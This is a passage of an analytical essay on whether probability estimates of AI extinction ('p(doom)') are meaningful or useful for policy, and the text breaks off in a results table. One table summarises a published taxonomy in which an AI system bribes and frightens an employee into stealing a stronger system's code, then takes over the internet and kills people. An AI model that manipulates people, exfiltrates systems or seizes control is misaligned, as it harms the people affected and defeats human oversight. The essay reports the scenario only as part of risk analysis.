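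Narayanan and Kapoor concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree and that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one. They therefore need to explain how unusual a danger must be before a probability for it is worthless. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) tests their argument on nuclear escalation. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war. James Acton, whom she cites, compared forecasting their use to predicting the 2024 American election from the results of elections before 1804. Acton still thinks people should try, because trying makes them consider how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. That is a good reason to attempt a forecast, though it doesn't make the resulting number accurate.

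### Why asteroids are different

Someone who understands a process well enough can calculate a probability without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from Sherlock Holmes, in which a thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Once Holmes works this out, he can calculate that the chance of catching the thief is exactly two-thirds.

Among existential risks, they think asteroid impacts are an exception because researchers can combine past cases with physics. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can fit a curve to the energy of an impact and how often impacts at least that energetic occur. A common form for such a curve is:

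N(E) = C × E^(−b)

N(E) is the number of impacts per year with energy E or more, and C and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. They extend the curve to impacts larger than any they have observed. They then use measurements from nuclear tests and some assumptions about physics to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The value of the curve at that energy is the yearly rate of catastrophe.

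Suppose, using invented numbers, that impacts of one unit of energy happen once a year and that each tenfold increase in energy makes them eight times rarer. If it takes a million units to ruin agriculture, such an impact happens about once every 262,000 (8⁶) years, so the chance per century is about 0.04%. If impacts became nine times rarer at each step instead of eight, that chance would only halve.

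The same method gives much worse results for human behaviour. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal used a dataset of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which deadlier attacks become rarer along a similar curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gave a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years, a number titotal advises against taking seriously. The curve fits the data over three orders of magnitude and was extended over seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

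A similar curve for deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. There are far fewer deaths to count, and they would reflect today's AI, while the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. Researchers have tried deduction instead, for instance by assuming that human-level AI needs roughly as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call such assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were right, they would help predict when human-level AI will arrive, but not whether people could control it.

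A reader who commented on their essay noticed another difference between asteroids and AI. An asteroid's path doesn't depend on people, so a forecaster can estimate the risk if nobody intervenes, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no natural "do nothing" case, because it exists only if people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want products that do what they ask. The commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here. That goes too far, since a forecaster can compare the risk under two specified policies, but a government can't work out from "10%" alone how much any policy would help.

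### Judgment and made-up numbers

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has only her judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a subjective estimate needs something to reason from, and that calling it subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They point to a 2022 tournament in which the estimates of the more worried AI experts and the less worried superforecasters differed by at least a factor of 100. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

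One person's estimate can also change a great deal without much new evidence. The forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%* gives a figure to two decimal places. Its author had earlier used an adjustment method that lowered the estimate by more than a factor of ten, and now calls that method "completely wrong".

These objections don't rule out giving a probability to a one-off event. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended the practice, and Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him. Every election is unique in some respects, yet people forecast elections usefully. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the evidence about AI extinction is too poor at present. They accept that this could change, though they "aren't holding [their] breath".

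Alexander has also argued that a made-up number can be better than none. titotal illustrates this with the population of Tanzania. Most people don't know it, but they know it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so even a guess adds some information. titotal accepts this but replies that the guess will probably be poor. A guess about extinction can also be much further off. Anyone can narrow Tanzania's population to about five orders of magnitude, since it isn't a microstate and the largest countries have around a billion people. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit, and could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

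The wording of a question can greatly change the probability people give. Researchers asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two medians is wrong by several orders of magnitude. titotal attributes the gap to anchoring, the tendency for a guess to stay close to numbers a person has just considered. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. The respondents were also members of the public, and specialists may be harder to sway.

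People can also overestimate a risk by trying to be modest. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the chance of a supereruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is 700 times too high. The example is a good reply to anyone who says 10% for AI only because they don't want to sound sure. It doesn't show that the right figure is tiny, because nobody has evidence about superintelligence equivalent to what scientists have about Yellowstone.

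Breaking the problem into steps doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the errors multiply along with the probabilities. titotal notes that the results tend to follow a lognormal distribution, which can span many orders of magnitude. If a forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of two at each of six steps, and the errors are independent, the final answer is typically wrong by a factor of more than five.

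titotal concludes that the estimates are so uncertain that they confuse people more than they inform them.

### What governments owe to people who disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a minister who restricts AI because of a 10% risk of extinction must be able to explain the 10% to the people the restriction hurts, and she can't do that unless the forecaster has explained it to her.

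They give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly for anyone to download and modify. The burden would fall mostly on the people and companies that use such models, and they could reasonably ask why they should accept it. Citing expert opinion would be a poor answer if the experts were relying only on intuition. Darren Jones's letter calling for a treaty cited Hubinger's figure in the way they object to.

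Their principle is hard to apply consistently. Reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many laws, and people who think AI might kill them could also complain that companies are exposing them to a danger they never accepted. A government can also justify a restriction without a probability of extinction. If tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a minister could publish the results and use them to defend a restriction. The legitimacy argument is convincing against a policy that rests on the percentage alone.

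### Reasons to expect inflated estimates

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and anyone who believes that will take its dangers seriously. In the smaller AI safety community, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and worries a great deal about AI. With little evidence to change their minds, people may keep the beliefs they arrived with. Published medians can then become a starting point for everyone else. titotal describes how a prominent thinker says 5%, others defer to it, and 5% comes to look like the moderate view.

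These are plausible reasons for suspicion, but they don't show how large the error is. People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing would join the field even if the arguments were correct, so we can't tell from its membership whether they are. Other biases lower estimates. titotal mentions normalcy bias (assuming the future will resemble the present) and the ostrich effect (avoiding information because it is frightening).

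Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is weaker. Since the logarithmic scoring rule penalizes a mistaken 0% infinitely, they argue that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. In a footnote they say, more accurately, that the rule rewards her for reporting the mean, when her "true belief" may be closer to the median. Suppose she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. The mean looks alarming, but it is also her actual probability of disaster, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration. (Their further argument, that no realistic track record would expose a forecaster who overstates very rare risks, doesn't depend on this one.)

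They mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but find the reasons for thinking so less persuasive. They set those reasons aside on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof.

### Reputation in place of evidence

Hubinger's post in September 2026 prompted new criticism, much of it about why the public believed him. Gold points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Neither had a decade of professional experience or broad knowledge of biology, infrastructure and government. Gold thinks most people who hear a percentage from Anthropic's head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate.

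He is probably right about what people assume, but longer careers wouldn't solve the problem. Hinton has studied neural networks for decades and found the same figure reasonable. If Narayanan and Kapoor are correct, experience doesn't help much because nobody has the necessary evidence.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says a well-known expert backs it with reputation instead of data. She also rejects the idea that averaging many experts' answers makes them reliable. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but not an error the whole group shares. These figures also change easily in the retelling. Shendruk herself describes Hubinger's 10% as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, although his estimate covered a decade.

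The economist Tim Harford (2026) observes in *The problem with P(doom)* that people make predictions for conversation, attention and reputation as well as to help with decisions. Even an accurate forecast may not help with a decision. He retells a story about a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfect, but the planners hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government could know that the risk from AI was exactly 10% without knowing whether to worry about engineered viruses, a rogue system or a slow loss of control, which call for different defences.

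The Cosmos Institute distinguishes "proximate" from "ultimate" estimates. During Covid, hospitalization rates and the severity of cases were proximate estimates. Epidemiologists fed them into models to estimate the infection fatality rate, the ultimate figure, and could compare the results with actual deaths. If someone had said in early 2020 that the virus killed 10% of those infected instead of 1%, epidemiologists would soon have seen the mistake in hospital data. AI researchers can also measure proximate quantities, such as when an AI system deceives people or how often a safety technique fails, but they have no tested model for turning those measurements into a probability of extinction.

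The essay goes too far in claiming that p(doom) can't be wrong about the world and therefore tells people nothing about it. A single dry day doesn't refute a 30% chance of rain either. Weather forecasters can earn trust over many similar predictions, as the essay says superforecasters do, while people predicting extinction can't. Still, nearer-term findings can give people a reason to raise or lower their estimates, even if nobody can calculate by how much. For example, it would be strange to leave one's p(doom) unchanged if every known safety technique failed on larger models.

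### Whether words would do better

Hickman, who was a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus when she replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks critics overlook how badly words convey likelihood. People can't avoid making claims about the future, and they interpret "very unlikely" in very different ways. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. They reached 70% on February 11, 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24. The percentages showed readers how the forecasters' views were changing. But an invasion is an easier case than extinction from AI, because countries have invaded their neighbours many times and the outcome was known within weeks.

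Narayanan and Kapoor reply that numbers are a poor way to communicate too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by describing her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimist. They can state the disagreement that precisely only because Khan gave a number.

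Numbers also let people check whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of AI extinction at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures contradict each other, because the chance that the attack happens and extinction follows is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's estimate for extinction overall. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports her case, because nobody would have spotted it if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely".

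She also argues that forecasts keep people accountable, since someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when they call AI all hype. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where people can build a track record, but warn that such questions are often narrower than they sound. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A good record on milestones is also only indirect evidence of skill at predicting extinction, because someone could correctly predict every new capability and still be wrong about whether people will stay in control.

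### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than their title might suggest. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and think it may help companies and other private decision-makers. They think forecasters can keep publishing but should explain their methods and evidence. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", and think governments should reject them.

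The first commenter under the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The commenter also suggested that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high, since a policy that is worthwhile at zero risk may be far too weak at 20%.

The authors answer that people who want to limit freedom must justify their estimates and people who oppose the limits needn't, a burden of proof they had already set out in a footnote. This can support a decision not to restrict AI yet, but not the factual claim that restrictions are unnecessary. The claim that restrictions would increase the risk also needs its own evidence. They could have such evidence without knowing the size of the risk, just as a doctor can know that smoking is bad for a patient without knowing the patient's chance of a heart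 attack, but in 2024 they left that argument for a later essay.

People can also dispute who should bear the burden of proof. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but a publisher doesn't have to do the same for a book. Which rule should apply to AI is a political question, and the lack of a good probability doesn't answer it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance that within a decade people will develop technology they can't be confident of surviving is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. The post doesn't specify which precautions, so someone could accept its argument and still oppose a ban.

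Narayanan and Kapoor later compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species, in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Later that year, in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) looked for agreement with the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The two sides agreed that AI would mostly remain a normal tool until "strong" artificial general intelligence arrived, if it ever did. If so, events before then may provide little evidence about which side is right about extinction. The AI Futures Project still rejects much of Narayanan and Kapoor's framework in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan was defending the framework in October 2026, in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show.

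They discuss the burden of proof most fully in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argue that a policy needs stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure, and think that requiring licenses for models or restricting models that anyone can download would need much more justification.

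The 2026 essay also gives some of the missing argument against restrictions. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the leading models within months, so the authors expect limits on access to gain little time. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could make the limits entirely ineffective and leave society unprepared. They would rather put the effort into resilience, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. These measures would be useful however small the risk of extinction is.

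This is a reasonable case about misuse, the essay's subject, but it is less convincing about loss of control. Resilience includes recovering from harm and learning from it, as companies did after the early internet worms, and nobody can recover from extinction. If a capable AI system were trying to defeat people's defences, better-protected hospitals and power grids would help, but they might not be enough. Someone who thinks that scenario is plausible will want some protection before the first failure, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about unreliable probabilities doesn't show that the scenario is implausible.

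## The case that estimates are needed to decide what gets attention

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. A government that takes this advice still has to decide how to divide money and attention between AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and hospital waiting lists. People who defend estimates argue that anyone making this decision already relies on some view of how likely each danger is, and might as well write it down. Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *The Future of Humanity*, writing that people often treat humanity's future as "a topic for idle speculation" even though their assumptions about it shape public policy.

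### The guess inside a budget

Suppose a ministry has $1 billion for preventing catastrophes and spends all of it on pandemics. Its officials may say that they take no position on AI. But if they thought AI had a one in three chance of killing everyone within a decade, and that $100 million would reduce that chance, they would presumably have found the $100 million. Their budget treats the risk from AI as small, or else treats the money as useless against it. Nobody can tell which from the budget alone. If the officials write "under one in a million", or "5%, but we can't do anything about it", a critic knows what to attack. (Planners who would rather do without probabilities need some other rule for dividing the money.)

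In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) writes that when fellow philosophers confidently dismiss the risk from AI, he usually can't tell whether they think it is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable, but they need different replies, and he would know which to give if the philosophers stated a rough probability.

A number also gives critics something more definite to dispute than an assurance that a technology is very safe. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price gives the example of the space shuttle. After Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told investigators that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, who put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for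 270 years and expected to lose only one, so people can see that something is wrong with the figure without a long flight record. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of the crew.

The comparison with the shuttle makes forecasts of AI extinction look better grounded than they are, since the shuttle's engineers had designed the parts they were worried about and nobody has built a superintelligence. Price accepts that AI experts are further from what they are warning about, but he thinks the difference is one of degree, because nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle either. He writes that "there is no alternative to working with these rough materials" when doing nothing is one of the options.

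### Ord's comparison of risks

Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* contains the best-known attempt to compare such dangers. Ord estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, counting an irreversible collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI with goals that conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
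| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These estimates predate ChatGPT, so they are not a current forecast. Ord warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. With errors of that size, engineered pandemics could be more dangerous than AI, so we can't use the table to decide which of the two deserves more money. But his figure for AI is 100,000 times his figure for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a guess about AI could be off by far more than a factor of three, and they are probably right. Even if Ord's figure for AI were a thousand times too high, though, it would still be a hundred times his figure for asteroids.

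So a government that pays people to look for asteroids and pays nobody to study dangerous AI owes its citizens an explanation. It may have a good one, since astronomers can find large asteroids cheaply and know what they are looking for. Ord's table compares the sizes of risks, but a government also needs to know how much its next dollar would reduce each one. Comparisons like his also remain incomplete. *Extinction of the human species*, a more recent review of possible causes, gives experts' judgments of likelihood only "where available".

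Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, wants a public set of estimates that people can argue about. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he says that people at congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say what probability they start from. If researchers publish what experts and accurate forecasters think, a participant can say that she is much less worried than both groups and explain what they missed. Karger adds that both groups might be wrong.

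He compares this with inflation. Since the 1960s, the Survey of Professional Forecasters has regularly asked economists what they expect inflation, growth and unemployment to be, which lets officials follow how expectations change. Unlike inflation forecasters, people who forecast extinction don't soon find out whether they were right, so a repeated survey about AI would record what they believe and when they changed their minds without showing that they forecast well. People may also defer to whatever number somebody publishes, a danger titotal described.

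Karger thinks such numbers are of limited use to a minister. It is very hard, he says, to rely on a "black box number" from a group of people that somebody recruited online, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain what is driving the risk. He helps to produce an index of retail sales for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and officials there use it because they can see the model and the data behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly demand that forecasters explain their reasoning. Unlike them, Karger would publish the estimates even before anyone can explain them well, as a starting point for argument.

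### How Gowers chose what to worry about

Individuals also have to ration their attention, and they rarely use a table of estimates to do it. In an October 2026 essay, Gowers writes that until recently climate change was his "anxiety of choice". He knew that many intelligent people were more worried about AI, and that he had thought about it much less than about the climate.

Part of him didn't want to look into the risk. He wondered how he could face his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years and didn't make a big effort to prevent it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for a similar reason, after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

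Gowers started reading seriously about the risk only after he agreed to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In September he said he was setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and he invited Gowers to join its scientific advisory panel. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be and because the stakes were so high. He calculated that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected eight million lives.

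For years, then, Gowers worried about AI as though it were the smaller danger, without having worked out whether it was. Defenders of estimates say everybody does this. His account also suggests that an unexamined guess may be too low, since he had a motive not to examine it. Yet he started because a colleague asked him, not because a published percentage persuaded him, and he still has no settled figure of his own. A person can decide that a question deserves a few weeks of reading just because she can't rule the risk out, but a number becomes more useful when she has to decide how much to give up.

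### When the number changes the decision

How sure someone needs to be before acting depends on how bad a mistake would be. Price takes an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse.

Price suggests a standard for AI based on commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights. He would treat that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Almost every estimate in the p(doom) debate is far above it, so by this standard risks of 1% and 10% are both far too high. But one standard can't suit every decision, since a government should need much less evidence to fund some research than to stop companies from building AI.

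A standard formula from cost–benefit analysis gives each measure its own threshold. Let p be the probability of extinction without the measure, r the fraction of that risk the measure removes, L the loss if extinction happens and C the cost of the measure. The measure lowers the probability from p to p(1 − r), so it prevents an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost when that amount is greater than C, which means when p is above:

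p* = C/(rL)

The inputs below are illustrative. Suppose L is 8 billion lives at $1 million each, or $8 quadrillion. A $100 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk has a threshold of $100 billion ÷ (0.01 × $8 quadrillion), or 0.125%. The table adds a cheaper measure and a much more expensive one, and shows whether each measure would be worth its cost under three different estimates of the risk.

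| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold | Estimate of 0.1% | Estimate of 1% | Estimate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | $1 billion | 0.1% | about 0.013% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| Large safety programme | $100 billion | 1% | about 0.13% | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| Slowdown in AI development | $10 trillion | 10% | 1.25% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |

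If these inputs were right, people who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 1% would have good reason to argue about the $100 billion programme, but not about the research grants, which both should support, or the slowdown, which both should reject. The case for the slowdown depends heavily on whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

The difference between 30% and 70% doesn't matter for any of the three. People who hold those two views would disagree about a measure that removed a tenth of the risk only if it cost something like $400 trillion, more than three years of world output. The argument between 30% and 70% is therefore close to idle for public policy of this kind, though it may matter to a 35-year-old deciding how much to save for retirement.

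In the formula, r affects the answer as much as p does, and nobody has measured r for any large AI policy. If the $100 billion programme removed only 0.01% of the risk, its threshold would rise to 12.5%, and even someone who agreed with Hubinger's 10% should vote against it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make extinction more likely, r is negative, so a slowdown isn't justified at any p, and a higher p(doom) strengthens the case against it.

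People can also dispute the other two inputs. American government departments have valued a life at more than $10 million, and using that figure would lower every threshold at least tenfold. Including the value of future generations could lower the thresholds so far that almost any measure would pass, a well-known problem with extreme stakes. But a slowdown might also delay medical treatments that AI would have helped discover, and C should include the people who would die waiting for them.

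The host of the show Doom Debates, who regularly asks his guests for their p(doom), defended the practice in an online dispute over whether p(doom) is a "dumb meme". He granted that if most people agreed the risk was somewhere between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of a debate. But more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, either because they reject the question or because they give figures such as 0.1%. He thought a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. He estimated that the question may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a single yes or no, but he considered that bit important.

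The threshold calculation supports him on this. Estimates of 0.1% and 90% fall on opposite sides of the thresholds for the two larger measures, while 30% and 70% fall on the same side of all three. Another participant, a forecaster, admitted that his own estimate had moved between 60% and 80% without making any difference to what he ought to do. With these inputs, the calculation also gives the same answer across that range.

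The host goes too far in saying that Tegmark's and Ball's numbers explain their different policies. Ball could oppose a restriction because he thinks its drawbacks would be too great or it wouldn't work, and people sometimes pick a probability to suit a policy they already favour. Other participants complained that giving a p(doom) treats the future as something that will happen whatever people decide to do.

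### Whether it helps to rank the scenarios

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could be involved in killing all or almost all humans by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. Every such scenario fits at least one category, and one that fits several goes into whichever comes first on the list. The paper doesn't rank the scenarios. Critics who compare AI catastrophe to alien invasion say that ranking them is a waste of time.

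The paper includes a story for each category but no solutions, so the measures on the right of this table are not from the paper.

| Who intends to kill | How it happens in the story | A measure that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and dominate the economy. Solar panels replace farmland and people starve. | Laws that reserve land and political power for humans |
| States | Military drones attack automatically when an enemy crosses a "red line", and border clashes grow into a world war. | Requiring a human decision before an attack |
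| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its own government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff. | Inspection of private laboratories |
| Individuals | Terrorists and their AI systems rehearse in simulated worlds until their plan works. | Monitoring by AI companies for dangerous use |
| An AI system | A social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into stealing the code of a more capable system. The two take over the internet, and the AI systems eventually use the last humans as raw material. | Better security at AI companies, and alignment research |

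Comparing these routes can help someone choose what to work on, even if she refuses to give a p(doom). Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects that cost the same. Let s be the share of the total risk that comes from the route a project addresses, and let r now be the fraction of that route's risk that the project removes. The project's expected benefit is p × s × r × L. Since p and L are the same for both projects, the foundation only needs to compare s × r.

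If AI takeover accounts for 60% of the total risk and better security would remove a twentieth of that, security would reduce the total by 3%. If companies with pathogens account for 10% and inspections would remove a fifth of that, inspections would reduce the total by 2%. Security is the better choice whether the total risk is 0.1% or 50%.

Ranking only helps people who have already decided to spend something, so it doesn't answer a critic who puts the probability of extinction at one in a trillion. It also requires some idea of how the total risk is divided, and Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities.

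The categories are based on who is to blame, which is often a poor guide to prevention. Several kinds of killer could use a pathogen, so a better vaccine system would help in more than one row of the table. The list is more useful for finding gaps. For example, an alignment researcher might overlook that extinction is still possible when AI systems do what people tell them, as in the war story, where the drones are carrying out their governments' policies.

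The stories may mislead readers, because details such as drone shows and a bag of cash make them more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told. Critch and Tsimerman wrote them to answer people who ask "But how?" and to make the subject less embarrassing to raise in public, which the stories can do without being forecasts.

### When an "if" becomes a "then"

Philosophers were arguing about this kind of story long before large language models. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticized ethicists who debated what nanotechnology might do to human beings, such as making them immortal or connecting their minds to machines. He argued that they began by suggesting that a technology might be possible and ended by demanding attention to its consequences, as though it were coming. As a result, he wrote, "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

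Nordmann's clearest example is ageing. If people could stop ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. He thinks people shorten this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder now, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Extrapolating a trend can have the same effect. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at close to the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that spelling words by concentrating isn't a step towards transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to continue.

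This matters because he considers ethical concern a scarce resource. Ethicists discussed thought-controlled machines but paid less attention to deep brain stimulation, which was already changing patients' moods. He contrasted their debate with the response to global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it, rather than calling for an ethics of life under water.

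Nordmann also criticised Bostrom, who had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of moving from "we can't be certain it won't happen" to treating the two outcomes as equally likely, and of putting the burden of proof on sceptics when it belongs with believers. This is unfair to the passage, which says only that the possibility is worth considering. But Bostrom didn't say how likely he thought it was, so a reader could easily think he was claiming more.

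A good estimate protects against the mistake that worries Nordmann, because it includes a probability for the "if". A forecaster makes this mistake when she quotes only her probability of extinction if somebody builds superintelligence, and forgets to multiply it by the probability that anybody will. Someone who never writes down either number can make the same mistake without noticing. Nordmann could answer that false numbers only make a fantasy look respectable, as Narayanan and Kapoor also complain.

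In his paper, he distinguishes reasonable extrapolation from fantasy by checking whether the vision is guiding research that people are funding now. Immortality through nanotechnology mostly failed that test in 2007, but superintelligence passes it today because several well-funded companies say they are trying to build it. He still might not want a probability of extinction, since he would rather ask why people should accept a company's plan for the future at all. A legislator could put that question to OpenAI or Anthropic without estimating the probability.

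The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to him in 2008. She didn't dispute that attention is limited, but argued that likelihood alone shouldn't determine how it is rationed, because an unlikely outcome may deserve preparation if it would be bad enough. She also argued that ethicists who discussed only present or probable problems would have nothing to say about where science ought to go, and would have to abandon some of the most important work in ethics. She called the concern about speculation a red herring and thought people should concentrate on whatever would do the most good.

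Roache has the better argument about scarcity. If concern is scarce, people need a way to divide it, and putting the present first would have meant ignoring climate change until the floods arrived. But her rule depends on likelihoods as well as values. Without some limit on how far-fetched a danger may be, whoever imagines the worst outcome gets the most attention. Applying her rule to AI therefore requires the kind of estimate that Nordmann thinks nobody can honestly make.

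Other philosophers would restrict speculation without banning it. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson allows unrealistic examples in basic moral theory when the theory is supposed to hold even in extreme cases, but he thinks they can do harm in applied ethics by diverting attention from urgent problems. Armin Grunwald says speculation about future technology should never count as applied ethics. He accepts it if the speaker makes clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, which people who give a p(doom) figure usually don't do.

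### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

After ChatGPT's release, people again feared that extinction would draw all the concern away from other problems. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Marcus made a similar argument in September 2026, writing that AI is already causing harm and that the constant focus on the end of the world "has made the situation worse".

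Price answered *Nature* by asking why people shouldn't care about both present and future dangers. Rules for AI have to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit the choices available later. He admits that time and money are finite, but thinks this is a reason for the people focused on each to work together. An independent audit, for example, could test the same model for racial bias and for a tendency to deceive its developers.

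Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Each person saw either no headlines or five headlines with opening lines, all about existential risks, all about immediate harms, or all about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike.

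Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed their ratings. The P-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many effects at once.

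| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
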